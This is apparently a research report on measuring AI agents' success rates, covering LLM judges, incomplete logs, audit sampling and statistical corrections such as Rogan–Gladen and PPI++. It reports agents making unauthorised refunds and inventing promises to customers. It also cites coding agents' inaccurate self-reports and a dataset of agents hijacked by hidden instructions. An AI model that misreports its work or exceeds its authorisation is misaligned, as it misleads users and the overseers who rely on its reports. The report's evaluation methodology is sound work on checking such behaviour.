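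| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge: faults flagged | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Full-transcript judge: faults flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% |
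| Stops before acting | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% |

The share of faults flagged can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the faults with unchanged replies. Paired discrimination was zero in both tests. Anyone who looked only at the share flagged would have wrongly concluded that the judge had become worse at detecting faults.

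Supplying the missing steps helps most when the judge is also told to check them. In another test, Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked it only whether the reply gave a reason for complaint. Paired discrimination on the four hidden faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when the judge had to check each step.

The last row of the table shows that a judge can miss a fault even when the transcript contains everything needed to find it. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a linked subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The judge passed the run after going through all six steps and finding that the agent had followed the procedure. It caught invented vouchers in all eight runs that contained one, but caught other invented promises in only one of 42 runs.

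The experiment does not establish how often real successes and failures leave the same record. Mohammadi's program kept the original reply even when it changed the refund, whereas a real agent usually reports what it did. When Qwen2.5-14B handled 60 requests, it stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of the 60 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. A judge that saw only the replies flagged 11 of these 13 runs and 18 of the other 47, so the replies contained some evidence of the faults. The judge that checked every step flagged six of the 13 and four of the 47.

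### Claude's success rate in the Economic Index

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates success from partial records. Claude judged a sample of one million conversations from the chat service Claude.ai and another of one million records from the API, the interface through which companies build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. Claude rated 67% of the conversations and 49% of the API records as successful.

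A Claude.ai conversation can include many exchanges, but an API record contains one request and one response. Some API records come from the middle of a session, and nothing in the requests links them to earlier ones.

Appel and colleagues tested their classifiers before using them. For Claude.ai, they compared the classifiers' ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations in which users had given feedback. For the API, they tested on internal and synthetic data. Neither set fully represents real use. A simple classifier of success agreed with the human ratings better than a complex one, and the researchers describe the final measures as directionally accurate but not exact.

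Directional accuracy can support the finding that success falls on harder tasks, but not the figure of 67%. With a million conversations, the standard error from sampling is about 0.05 percentage points, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the classifier. If it had the airline judge's sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80%, the true rates would be 67% for Claude.ai and 41% for the API. With the same sensitivity but a specificity of 60%, they would be 54% and 18%. The error rates may also differ between the two kinds of record, because a single exchange gives the classifier less information.

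Of the several possible causes of the 18-point gap in success rates between Claude.ai and the API, the mix of tasks seems to explain little. Computer and mathematical work makes up 52% of API use and 36% of Claude.ai use, and Claude put the success rate of software development on Claude.ai at 61%, compared with 67% for all tasks there. If all computer and mathematical work succeeded at 61%, giving Claude.ai the API's mix would lower its overall rate only to about 65.5%. API tasks are also shorter by Claude's estimate, at 1.7 hours of human work compared with 3.1, which should make them easier.

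Another possible cause is that people on Claude.ai can clarify their requests and correct mistakes until they get what they want, as Appel and colleagues suggest.

Treating each exchange as a separate record may also create part of the gap. Suppose Claude fixes a bug in the last of a session's ten exchanges. A classifier that checks for a completed task will pass only one of the ten records, while one that checks whether each response was useful may pass all ten. Long sessions also produce more records. If one session succeeds in a single exchange and another fails after nine, the success rate is 50% by session, but nine of the ten records come from the failed session.

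The published figures do not separate these causes. To measure the effect of the records, researchers could split Claude.ai conversations into single exchanges and have the same classifier rate both versions.

Anthropic (2026) also relates success to task length in the web version of the report. In the API data, success falls from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line reaches 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success falls more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

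METR's benchmark puts the corresponding length for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at two hours, but it measures something different from the Economic Index. METR assigns a fixed set of tasks, while users bring tasks they expect Claude to handle. Claude also estimates the task lengths in the Economic Index, using the same record from which it judges success. When a record contains one exchange from a long project, the estimate may cover only that exchange.

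The next edition, which uses data from February 2026, supports the idea that users affect success rates. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about five percentage points higher than newer users. The difference was about three points among people doing the same kind of task. Experienced users may be better at working with Claude, although the way they write could also influence the classifier.

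That edition also notes that the programming agent Claude Code splits its work into smaller API calls, which the index labels as separate tasks. As Claude Code's share of API traffic grows, the success rate per record becomes less informative about whole coding sessions. In a later edition covering the spring of 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. It reports that 93% of conversations in chat and its agent product Cowork produced an output such as a document, an explanation or code. This figure is not a success rate, because it counts outputs that may be wrong.

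### What coding logs leave out

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had GPT-5.4 search 20,574 coding sessions for cases in which a developer visibly objected to or corrected something the agent did. The first pass produced 29,896 records. In a second pass, the model checked each record against the log and rejected 13,778. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 records and judged 93% of that sample genuine.

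More than half of the rejected records relied on something the log could not show. The last column gives their shares of everything the first pass found.

| What the first pass overlooked | Share of rejected records | Share of all first-pass records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may have acted outside the log | 35.68% | 16.4% |
| The session ended before the agent could finish | 12.96% | 6.0% |
| The claim depended on unseen facts about the project | 8.70% | 4.0% |
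| The researchers' software had shortened the text | 0.38% | 0.2% |
| Total | 57.72% | 26.6% |

The first row describes a judge that treats an action missing from the log as one the agent did not take. The agent may have edited the file or run the command without the log recording it. The 35.68% is a share of rejected records, so it does not mean that agents act outside the log in a third of sessions.

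The model needed explicit instructions to catch these errors. In a test, Tang and colleagues removed the list of invalid categories from the second prompt, and the model accepted 74% of the records instead of 56%. They read 30 of the newly accepted records and found 27 false positives.

The 0.38% for shortened text probably understates the effect of truncation. It counts only records in which GPT-5.4 mistook a cut for something the agent or developer had done, so it misses problems that disappeared with the deleted text. The software kept the beginning and end of long agent messages and cut the middle, leaving as few as 500 characters per turn in very long sessions. To check the effect, Tang and colleagues repeated the first pass on 30 sessions without shortening them. The two sets of cases overlapped by 81.8%, which they take to mean that truncation rarely adds or removes a case. Nearly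 a fifth of the cases still appeared in only one set, though ordinary variation between two model runs could account for some of these.

Smyth and colleagues cite this study for the finding that 22.58% of cases involved inaccurate self-reports. That is about 3,640 of the 16,118 accepted records. Even if each came from a different session, they would affect at most 18% of the 20,574 sessions. This limit covers only the false reports that developers disputed and the model found, so it excludes cases where developers repaired the code without complaining in the log.

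Most of the logs also end without showing whether anyone fixed the problem. Only 9.33% of the accepted cases show a resolution. Tang and colleagues classify the others as unknown, because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works. Counting the unknown cases as unresolved would misclassify those where the problem was fixed but the developer didn't say so.

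### Forecasting from the opening of a run

Logs that break off may still support an estimate of the success rate. Suppose 100 airline logs end just after the agent has found the booking, and 60% of complete runs with the same opening succeeded. If the breaks were unrelated to the runs' outcomes, the best estimate is that 60 of the 100 runs succeeded, though the outcome of each run remains unknown.

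Evidence on agents gives little reason to expect accurate forecasts. In the coding runs that Kaddour and colleagues studied, estimates made partway through a run barely distinguished successes from failures. In Matsnev's household tasks, run length revealed most failures, but a run's length is unknown when its log ends early.

An evaluator can test a forecasting method on complete, scored runs by hiding everything after a chosen point and comparing the forecasts with the known outcomes. The test is fair only if the hidden part resembles what is missing from the incomplete logs. Cutting off every run at step ten, for example, would not reproduce a fault that interrupts only long runs.

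### What a log should preserve

To decide later whether a refund run succeeded, an evaluator needs the following:

- the customer's request and the version of the airline's rules that applied;
- every tool call with its arguments and result, including calls by subagents;
- a session number and position for each exchange, so that separate API records can be joined;
- the booking and refund records before and after the run;
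- the reason the run ended, and a mark wherever software shortened the text;
- any later message from the customer about the same refund.

Tang and colleagues likewise suggest saving snapshots of a project's state. They could not determine from the conversation what caused 26.85% of their accepted cases or nearly half of the inaccurate self-reports.

If the airline checks its database a month after the run, it may credit the agent with a refund that an employee issued after the customer complained. A database snapshot taken at the end of the run avoids this error. For payments that take days to process, the airline also needs a transaction number that links the payment to the agent's request.

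Privacy rules may prevent a company from keeping whole conversations. Appel and colleagues, for example, had permission to read only the Claude.ai conversations in which users had given feedback. An airline under such rules could delete the messages but keep the booking number, the amount due and the refund's final status. A checker could determine whether the customer received the right refund, but not whether the agent disclosed someone else's data.

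## Checking a random sample of runs and correcting the estimate

Suppose the airline can check 90 of the 900 runs that have an outcome. A random number generator picks the 90, and an employee looks up each refund in the payment records and finds that 54 of the runs succeeded. This gives an estimated success rate of 60% without relying on the agent's closing messages or the judge.

### What random selection guarantees

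When every run has the same chance of selection, a convincing false report is no more likely to enter the sample than an honest one. The sample's success rate can still differ from the true rate, but only by chance, so the evaluator can calculate how large the error is likely to be. For 90 runs and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 90), or 5.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70%, which excludes the 80% rate based on the agent's claims. Ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95% of such audits.

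The interval is wide because it ignores the other 810 runs, for which the evaluator still has claims and verdicts. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes using a judge's ratings to supplement human ratings rather than replace them. She criticises the common practice of comparing a judge with experts on a convenient set of examples, declaring the agreement sufficient and discarding the expert labels. Agreement can vary widely within one evaluation. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted κ between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects.

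### Correcting for known error rates

An evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity of a judge can work backwards from its pass rate to the true success rate. In the earlier formula for the share of runs marked as successes, q, collecting the terms that contain the true rate p gives

q = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p,

and solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

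Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It also works for an agent's claims, and in the running example both sources lead back to the true rate:

- For the claims, (0.80 + 0.425 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.425 − 1) = 0.225 / 0.375 = 0.60.
- For the judge, (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60.

The correction fails when the denominator is zero, as it is for a status field that always reads "success". It can also return impossible values, such as a success rate of −7% if the airline judge passed only 15% of a new set of runs. The cause would be either chance variation in the sample or error rates that do not apply to those runs.

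### Why a small denominator is costly

Dividing by 0.70 turns a one-point error in the judge's pass rate into a 1.4-point error in the estimate. For the claims, the divisor is 0.375, so a one-point error becomes 2.7 points. The correction multiplies the variance by the square of this factor, which is about 2.0 for the judge and about 7.1 for the claims.

The evaluator also has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate when n judged runs supply the pass rate, and a separate set of m₁ successes and m₀ failures supplies the error rates:

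[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

Suppose the airline estimates the judge's error rates from 54 successes and 36 failures outside the 900 runs. If the evaluator treats these rates as exact and keeps only the first term in the brackets, the standard error is 2.3 points and the 95% interval extends about 4.5 points on either side of the estimate. With all three terms, the standard error is 5.7 points and the interval extends 11 points each way.

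Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. The judge had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

The correction can become useless when the judge is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to judge the answers that a smaller model, Gemma 3, gave to biology questions. The correction's estimated denominator was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have done no better than guessing. The corrected intervals for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

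### Adding the judge's average error

An evaluator can avoid the division by estimating the judge's average error directly. Write y for a run's true outcome and f for the judge's verdict, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. Since y = f + (y − f) for every run, the same holds for the averages:

true success rate = judge's pass rate + average of (y − f).

The airline knows the judge's pass rate on all 900 runs. It needs the audit only for the average of y − f. In the 90 audited runs, the results might look like this:

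| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes the run | 49 | 7 | 56 |
| Judge fails the run | 5 | 29 | 34 |
| Total | 54 | 36 | 90 |

The judge passed 56 runs, two more than actually succeeded, so the average error is −2/90, or about −0.022. The corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.022 = 0.598, or 59.8%.

This estimate is more precise than the 60% from the audited outcomes alone. The outcomes have a variance of 0.24, while the error y − f has a variance of about 0.14 because it is zero for the 86% of runs that the judge scores correctly. With 90 audited runs, the standard error is about 3.9 points instead of 5.2, and the 95% interval runs from 52% to 68%.

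Both standard errors ignore the finite-population correction, which would lower them by about 5% because the airline has checked a tenth of the runs it wants to describe. If the airline instead wants to estimate the agent's success rate on future requests of the same kind, the 900 runs are themselves a sample. The standard error is about 4.1 points in that case, provided that the runs are independent.

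Statisticians call this method the difference estimator. It is also the basis of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge an adjustable weight λ. In the airline's case, the estimate would be

audited success rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on all runs − judge's pass rate on audited runs).

A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 gives the audited success rate alone. The evaluator chooses the weight that minimizes the variance. For the airline judge, that weight is 0.71, which lowers the standard error to 3.7 points. Fiedler points out that the best weight approaches zero as a judge approaches guessing. PPI++ then relies almost entirely on the audited runs, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by a number close to zero.

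### Auditing some runs more often than others

The airline may want to check more of the runs that the judge marked as failures, because those customers are more likely to need help. This does not bias the estimate if the airline decides each run's chance of selection in advance and weights the results accordingly.

Suppose it audits one in six of the 342 runs that the judge failed and one in 18 of the 558 runs that it passed. A typical sample looks like this:

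| | Audited | Succeeded | Each audited run stands for | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge fails the run | 57 | 9 | 6 runs | 54 |
| Judge passes the run | 31 | 27 | 18 runs | 486 |
| Total | 88 | 36 | | 540 |

The unweighted success rate among the audited runs is only 41% (36/88) because the sample contains so many suspected failures. The weighted estimate is 60% (540/900).

This weighting is called inverse-probability weighting. The general formula combines it with the judge's verdicts. If π is a run's probability of selection and A is 1 for an audited run and 0 for any other, the estimate is the average over all runs of

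f + (A/π) × (y − f).

In the example, the judge passed 558 runs. The nine successes it missed in the sample add 9 × 6 = 54, and the four failures it passed subtract 4 × 18 = 72, so the corrected estimate is 540 successes.

The formula also shows why a bad judge can't bias the estimate. A run with π = 1/6 has A/π = 6 in one sixth of all possible samples and 0 in the others, so A/π averages 1. The verdict f therefore cancels out, and the whole expression averages f + (y − f) = y.

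A bad judge makes the estimate less precise. If the judge passed every run, its average error would be −40 points, and the audit would correct 100% to 60% with a standard error of 5.2 points, the same as from the audited outcomes alone. If the judge were wrong about every run, it would pass 40%, and the audit would add 20 points on average, again giving 60% but with a standard error of 10.3 points. In this extreme case, the audited outcomes alone would give a more precise estimate than the difference estimator.

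Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested the weighted formula in simulations where the judge's error rates depended on the kind of run. The formula's bias stayed below 0.3 percentage points for all four simulated agents. The guarantee holds only if the value of f for a run does not depend on that run's audited outcome, which is an easy condition to violate. If the evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 90 audited outcomes, the judge will look more accurate on those runs than on the rest. Ameur and colleagues avoid this by dividing the runs into groups and predicting the outcomes in each group from audits in the others.

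### Which correction to use

Rogan–Gladen and PPI use the same information but differ greatly in precision. The table gives the standard errors for the running example if all error rates come from the same 90 audited runs.

| Method | Using the judge's verdicts | Using the agent's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Audited outcomes alone | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.2 points | 10.0 points |
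| Difference estimator | 3.9 points | 4.9 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 3.7 points | 4.6 points |

With Rogan–Gladen, the judge's 900 verdicts add nothing to the 90 audited outcomes, and using the agent's claims nearly doubles the standard error.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than an estimate from human labels alone. If the judge has equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case of a 50% success rate. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the conditions for greater precision. GPT-4.1-mini met them on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

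Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the variance of PPI is never higher than that of Rogan–Gladen and is equal only when the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight has an even lower variance. For yes-or-no outcomes, no well-behaved method that uses the same data has a lower variance than PPI++ with that weight in large samples.

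They also compared the methods on votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, revealing a random 10% of the votes to each method. The 90% confidence intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were poor at predicting votes, with denominators between 0.14 and 0.46. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, of which the methods used only 40 to 50 as labels. Without a judge, the usual formula would give an interval about 25 points wide for that many labels. PPI++ therefore limited the error from these judges but gained little, if anything, from their verdicts.

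Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because it can still work when the labelled runs have a different success rate from the rest. Suppose the airline has labels only from an older set of hard tasks, on which the agent succeeded 20% of the time. The judge passes 34% of those runs, so it overstates success by 14 points. The difference estimator would subtract those 14 points from the judge's 62% pass rate on the current runs and report 48%. Rogan–Gladen would still return 60%, provided that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets.

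This advantage disappears when the audited runs are a random sample of the runs being estimated, because the judge's average error then differs between the two only by chance. PPI++ or the weighted formula is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who can draw such a sample. Rogan–Gladen is an option when only older labels exist, but it is reliable only if the judge's error rates on the older runs also hold for the new ones, which is doubtful if the older runs came from another agent.

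Whichever method evaluators use, Fiedler recommends that they name it and report the number of labelled examples and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals for both rates. The report should also state which sources of chance variation the main interval covers.

### How many runs to audit

To estimate its success rate to within five percentage points either way, the airline would have to audit about 262 of its 900 runs if it used only the audited outcomes. The difference estimator would need about 173, and PPI++ about 153. These figures include the finite-population correction. At 11 minutes a run, PPI++ would cut the auditing time from about 48 hours to about 28.

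Kim's formula for planning an audit shows that there is a limit to what a judge can save. Let n* be the number of human reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge, N the number of runs the judge rates, π the share that people also review, and ρ the correlation between human and judge ratings. The required share satisfies

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − ρ²)(1 − π)/π].

If n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, for example, an evaluator with 2,000 judged runs needs 65 human reviews. Judging more runs would help little, because the number of reviews can't fall below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60.

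The airline judge scores 86% of the runs correctly, but its ρ² is about 0.50, so even an unlimited supply of its verdicts would reduce the number of human reviews needed by only about half. The agent's claims have a ρ² of 0.21, so they could reduce it by at most about a fifth.

### Where to spend the audit budget

Audits are most informative where the outcome is hardest to predict. If runs in a group succeed with probability m, the best audit rate for that group is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), which is largest when m is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain.

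In the running example, this rule barely changes how the evaluator divides the audits. Runs that the judge passes succeed 87% of the time and runs that it fails succeed 16% of the time, so outcomes are about equally uncertain in the two groups. With 90 audits, the best division is 54 passed and 36 failed runs, compared with 56 and 34 if the evaluator audits the same share of each group.

Kim found larger but still moderate reductions in human review when a judge is much more reliable on some runs than on others. When ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, separate audit rates reduced the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction was barely above 2%. Dividing reviews poorly between the groups can greatly increase the number needed. In an example with 1,000 judged items, the best plan needed 94 reviews, while another plan with the same precision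 needed 195 because it put most of them in the group where the judge was already reliable.

The evaluator doesn't know in advance which outcomes are hard to predict. Ameur and colleagues suggest a random pilot audit to find out, followed by a larger audit with adjusted sampling rates. In their simulations, auditing every group at the same rate gave a variance 7.7% above the lowest possible. The two-stage plan was 7.6% above it with 20,000 runs and 1.8% with 500,000. At the scale of most agent evaluations, auditing every group at the same rate is simpler and about as good.

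Audit rates that are too low can make the estimate erratic. Suppose the airline considers 800 of its 900 runs safe and audits only eight of them. Each audited run then represents 100 runs, so a single unexpected failure lowers the estimated success rate by 11 percentage points. Ameur and colleagues therefore set a minimum audit rate for every run.

A company may still accept a less precise estimate in order to find more failures. The plan that audited one in six of the runs the judge marked as failed had a standard error of 4.2 points, compared with 3.7 for an equal-rate audit of the same size that also used the judge's verdicts. But it uncovered 52 failed refunds, while the equal-rate audit would be expected to find 35.

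### Stopping early

An evaluator who updates the interval after every audited run, and stops once the result looks decisive, can't rely on an ordinary 95% interval. Each interval has a small chance of missing the true rate, so the chance that at least one misses grows with each update. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations and calculated an interval after each of up to 3,000 runs. Only 53.5% of the evaluations had ordinary intervals that all contained the true rate.

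The simplest remedy is to choose the number of audits in advance and calculate the interval once. A confidence sequence is more flexible because it gives an interval after every run, with at most a 5% chance that any of these intervals misses the true rate. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) traces the idea back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

*CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, builds such a sequence by testing every possible success rate. For each rate, such as 55%, it keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes like the money of a gambler who bets against that rate at fair odds. If the rate is the true one, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator discards each rate whose score reaches 20, and the remaining rates form the interval.

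In 99.5% of the evaluations simulated by Ameur and colleagues, every interval in the confidence sequence contained the true rate. This coverage requires wider intervals. Their version also assumes that the agent does not change and that tasks are drawn independently, so it does not suit repeated draws from a small, fixed set of runs.

*CELEUS* covers that case. It mostly selects examples with uncertain outcomes for checking and uses predicted scores for the rest. In tests on language-model tasks, which did not include agent runs, it reached the desired precision with 54% to 62% fewer checked examples than other methods. To extend the result from the fixed set to the wider population, *CELEUS* adds a margin that depends on the size of the whole set. For 900 independent runs and a 2.5% chance of error, this margin is 4.9 percentage points on either side, even if the evaluator checks every run.

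An evaluator who compares several versions of an agent can also stop once one is clearly better. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds one confidence sequence for the average automatic score and another for its average error, then combines them. The evaluation ends when the interval for the best version no longer overlaps the others.

### Several runs of the same task

The standard errors so far assume that the airline selects runs one by one. Suppose instead that the 900 runs cover 90 tasks, with ten runs each, and that the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 30% on the others. The overall rate is still 60%.

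To save effort, the evaluator might pick nine tasks at random and check all ten runs of each. This also produces 90 outcomes, but the standard error is 10.8 points, compared with 5.2 when the 90 runs are drawn from the full list and cover many more tasks. If six or seven of the nine tasks happened to be easy, the estimate would be too high, and checking all ten runs of each wouldn't correct it.

For new requests, Milletarì and Kundu's formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points even if the airline checks all 900 runs. Treating the runs as 900 independent tasks would give 1.6 points.

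Tasks can also resemble each other. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. When they treated the tasks as independent, they wrongly declared at least one agent better than another in 18.8% of the simulations. Treating each project as one unit reduced this to 3.5%. Fiedler similarly recommends calculating uncertainty by resampling the same unit the evaluator originally selected.

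### Audits that leave some runs out

Weighting cannot correct for runs that had no chance of selection. If the airline audits only the runs that the judge passes, it will find that about 87% of them succeeded. Multiplying this by the pass rate gives an estimate of 0.87 × 0.62 = 54%, which omits the 54 successful runs that the judge failed. Auditing only customer complaints or only short transcripts causes the same problem, but in those cases the evaluator may not know how the omitted runs differ.

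Researchers often check labels in a similar way because transcripts are long. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model searched agents' outputs for a certain behaviour. People reviewed 260 of the passages it flagged and confirmed 255. A second model rechecked 1,245 of the runs in which the first had found nothing, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. The review of flagged passages is good evidence that the flags were correct. But if both models missed the behaviour in the same run, no person would have seen it, so these checks don't establish how often it occurred. People could estimate how often both models missed it by reviewing a random sample of the runs that neither flagged.

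*AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of runs by agents hijacked by hidden instructions, comes closer to a proper audit. Its reviewers read in full 200 runs from each of six categories and found the labels 99.6% correct. Sampling equal numbers ensures that reviewers check enough runs from even a rare category. An accuracy figure for the whole collection would have to weight each category by its size.

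### Outcomes that no audit can recover

The airline may be unable to determine the true outcome of some runs in its random sample. The sandbox may no longer exist, or an employee may have issued the refund after the agent failed. Suppose the airline can't determine the outcome of nine of its 90 audited runs and finds 49 successes among the other 81. The success rate in the full sample is then between 49/90 and 58/90, or 54% and 64%, before allowing for sampling error. Replacing the nine runs with others that are easier to check would hide the problem, because runs with missing records may fail more often.

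The people who check the runs can also make mistakes. If they record 5% of the successful refunds as failures, the estimated success rate falls by three points, and auditing more runs won't correct this error. The checkers should work without seeing the judge's verdict, since reviewers in the study by Rosset and colleagues changed many of their decisions after reading the verifier's reasoning.

The airline can avoid some of these losses by drawing the audit sample before the agent starts work, then saving the complete transcript and a copy of the database for each selected run. Neither the agent nor the staff who handle its cases should know which runs were selected, because they might treat those runs differently. Sampling in advance would not recover outcomes for the 100 planned runs that ended without one.

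## Whether error rates measured on one agent hold for another

The airline audits 90 runs to learn how often the judge errs on its current agent. If it then tests nine more agents, it can reuse those error rates or audit 90 runs of each new agent, which would take about 150 hours at 11 minutes a run.

### The case for measuring once

Every agent faces the same judge with the same instructions, so reusing the judge's error rates seems fair, and it requires no new labels. Lee and colleagues point out that evaluators collect labels in advance because they are expensive, while new runs keep arriving. In their simulations, the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased when the true success rate they were estimating was 50% and the rate in the labelled runs was anywhere from 25% to 75%.

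*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a competing method but calls this robustness an advantage for evaluators who cannot choose where their labels come from. It also says that both methods need evidence that the judge behaves the same way on the new runs. For Rogan–Gladen, this means the judge's sensitivity and specificity must stay the same from one agent to the next.

### How a judge can err more on one agent

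Ameur and colleagues object that the transcripts a judge reads differ from agent to agent. A judge can therefore treat every agent the same way and still make more mistakes on some agents than on others.

Suppose the airline judge marks 90% of short failed runs as failures but only 50% of long ones. Three quarters of the failures by the current agent, A, are short, so the judge's specificity on A is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80. Only a quarter of the failures by another agent, B, are short, so the same judge's specificity on B is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60.

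Let p be an agent's true success rate, and let s and t be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that agent's runs. The evaluator corrects the pass rate with s₀ and t₀, which come from other runs. Ameur and colleagues show that, with enough data, the Rogan–Gladen estimate differs from p by

bias = [p × (s − s₀) + (1 − p) × (t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

- The term p × (s − s₀) covers the successes. It is negative if the judge misses more of this agent's successes than the evaluator assumes.
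- The term (1 − p) × (t₀ − t) covers the failures. It is positive if the judge passes more of this agent's failures than the evaluator assumes.
- The denominator enlarges the sum of the two. The weaker the judge was on the labelled runs, the larger the bias.

Agent B also succeeds in 60% of its runs. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both agents, but its specificity is 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B. The judge therefore passes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of B's runs. Correcting that pass rate with A's error rates gives (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 71.4%. This estimate is too high by 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.70, or 11.4 points. The uncorrected pass rate was 10 points too high, so the correction made the estimate slightly worse.

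Errors on successes and failures can also cancel out. If the judge recognised only 76.7% of B's successes, it would pass 62% of B's runs, and the correction would give the true 60%. Differences between transcripts that do not affect the judge's accuracy cause no bias.

### When the ranking reverses

Applying the same correction formula to every agent's pass rate can't fix a wrong ranking. As long as the formula's denominator is positive, the agent with the higher pass rate always gets the higher estimate.

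Suppose B succeeds in only 50% of its runs. The judge passes 65% of B's runs and 62% of A's. After correction, the estimated success rates are 64.3% for B and 60% for A, so the worse agent ranks first. As with claim rates, the order reverses when the worse agent's bias exceeds the better agent's by more than the true gap between them. Here B's bias is 14.3 points, A's is zero and the true gap is 10 points. B would rank above A at any true success rate over 44%.

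If a judge has the same error rates on two agents, its errors only shrink the measured gap between their success rates. For the example judge in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5, and dividing by 0.85 restores it. If the error rates differ between the agents, no single factor restores the true gap.

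A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it can compare agents. The airline judge is right about 86% of A's runs and 78% of B's. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 75% on both would make more mistakes but rank the agents correctly. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) traces this point to Bross's 1954 work in epidemiology.

### Evidence from web agents

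The runs that Lù and colleagues collected for *AgentRewardBench* suggest that a judge's sensitivity depends heavily on the length of the run. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that compared three judges' sensitivity on the shortest third of these runs with their sensitivity on the longest third, including runs that had hit a limit.

| Judge | Sensitivity on short runs | Sensitivity on long runs |
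|---|---|---|
| AER, an earlier judge design | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.48 |

The same analysis used error rates from all agents but one to correct the remaining agent's success rate. The corrected rates ranged from 18.6 points too low to 9.7 points too high. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they warn that it does not show that length causes the decline. Long runs may also involve harder tasks, for example. They have designed, but not carried out, an experiment that shows judges the same runs in different forms.

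Whether a judge overestimates or underestimates an agent's success rate can depend on the kind of task. Experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 35.9% of the tasks in VisualWebArena, which require interpreting images, while the GPT-4o judge marked 47.8% as successful. On the office tasks of WorkArena++, the experts' figure was 18.4% and the judge's was 11.5%. Correcting the judge's figure for one benchmark by subtracting the error measured on the other would make it less accurate.

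*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined the failed runs in this collection. One GPT-4o judge passed between 4.7% and 17.9% of them, depending on the agent. Two patterns pull these rates in opposite directions:

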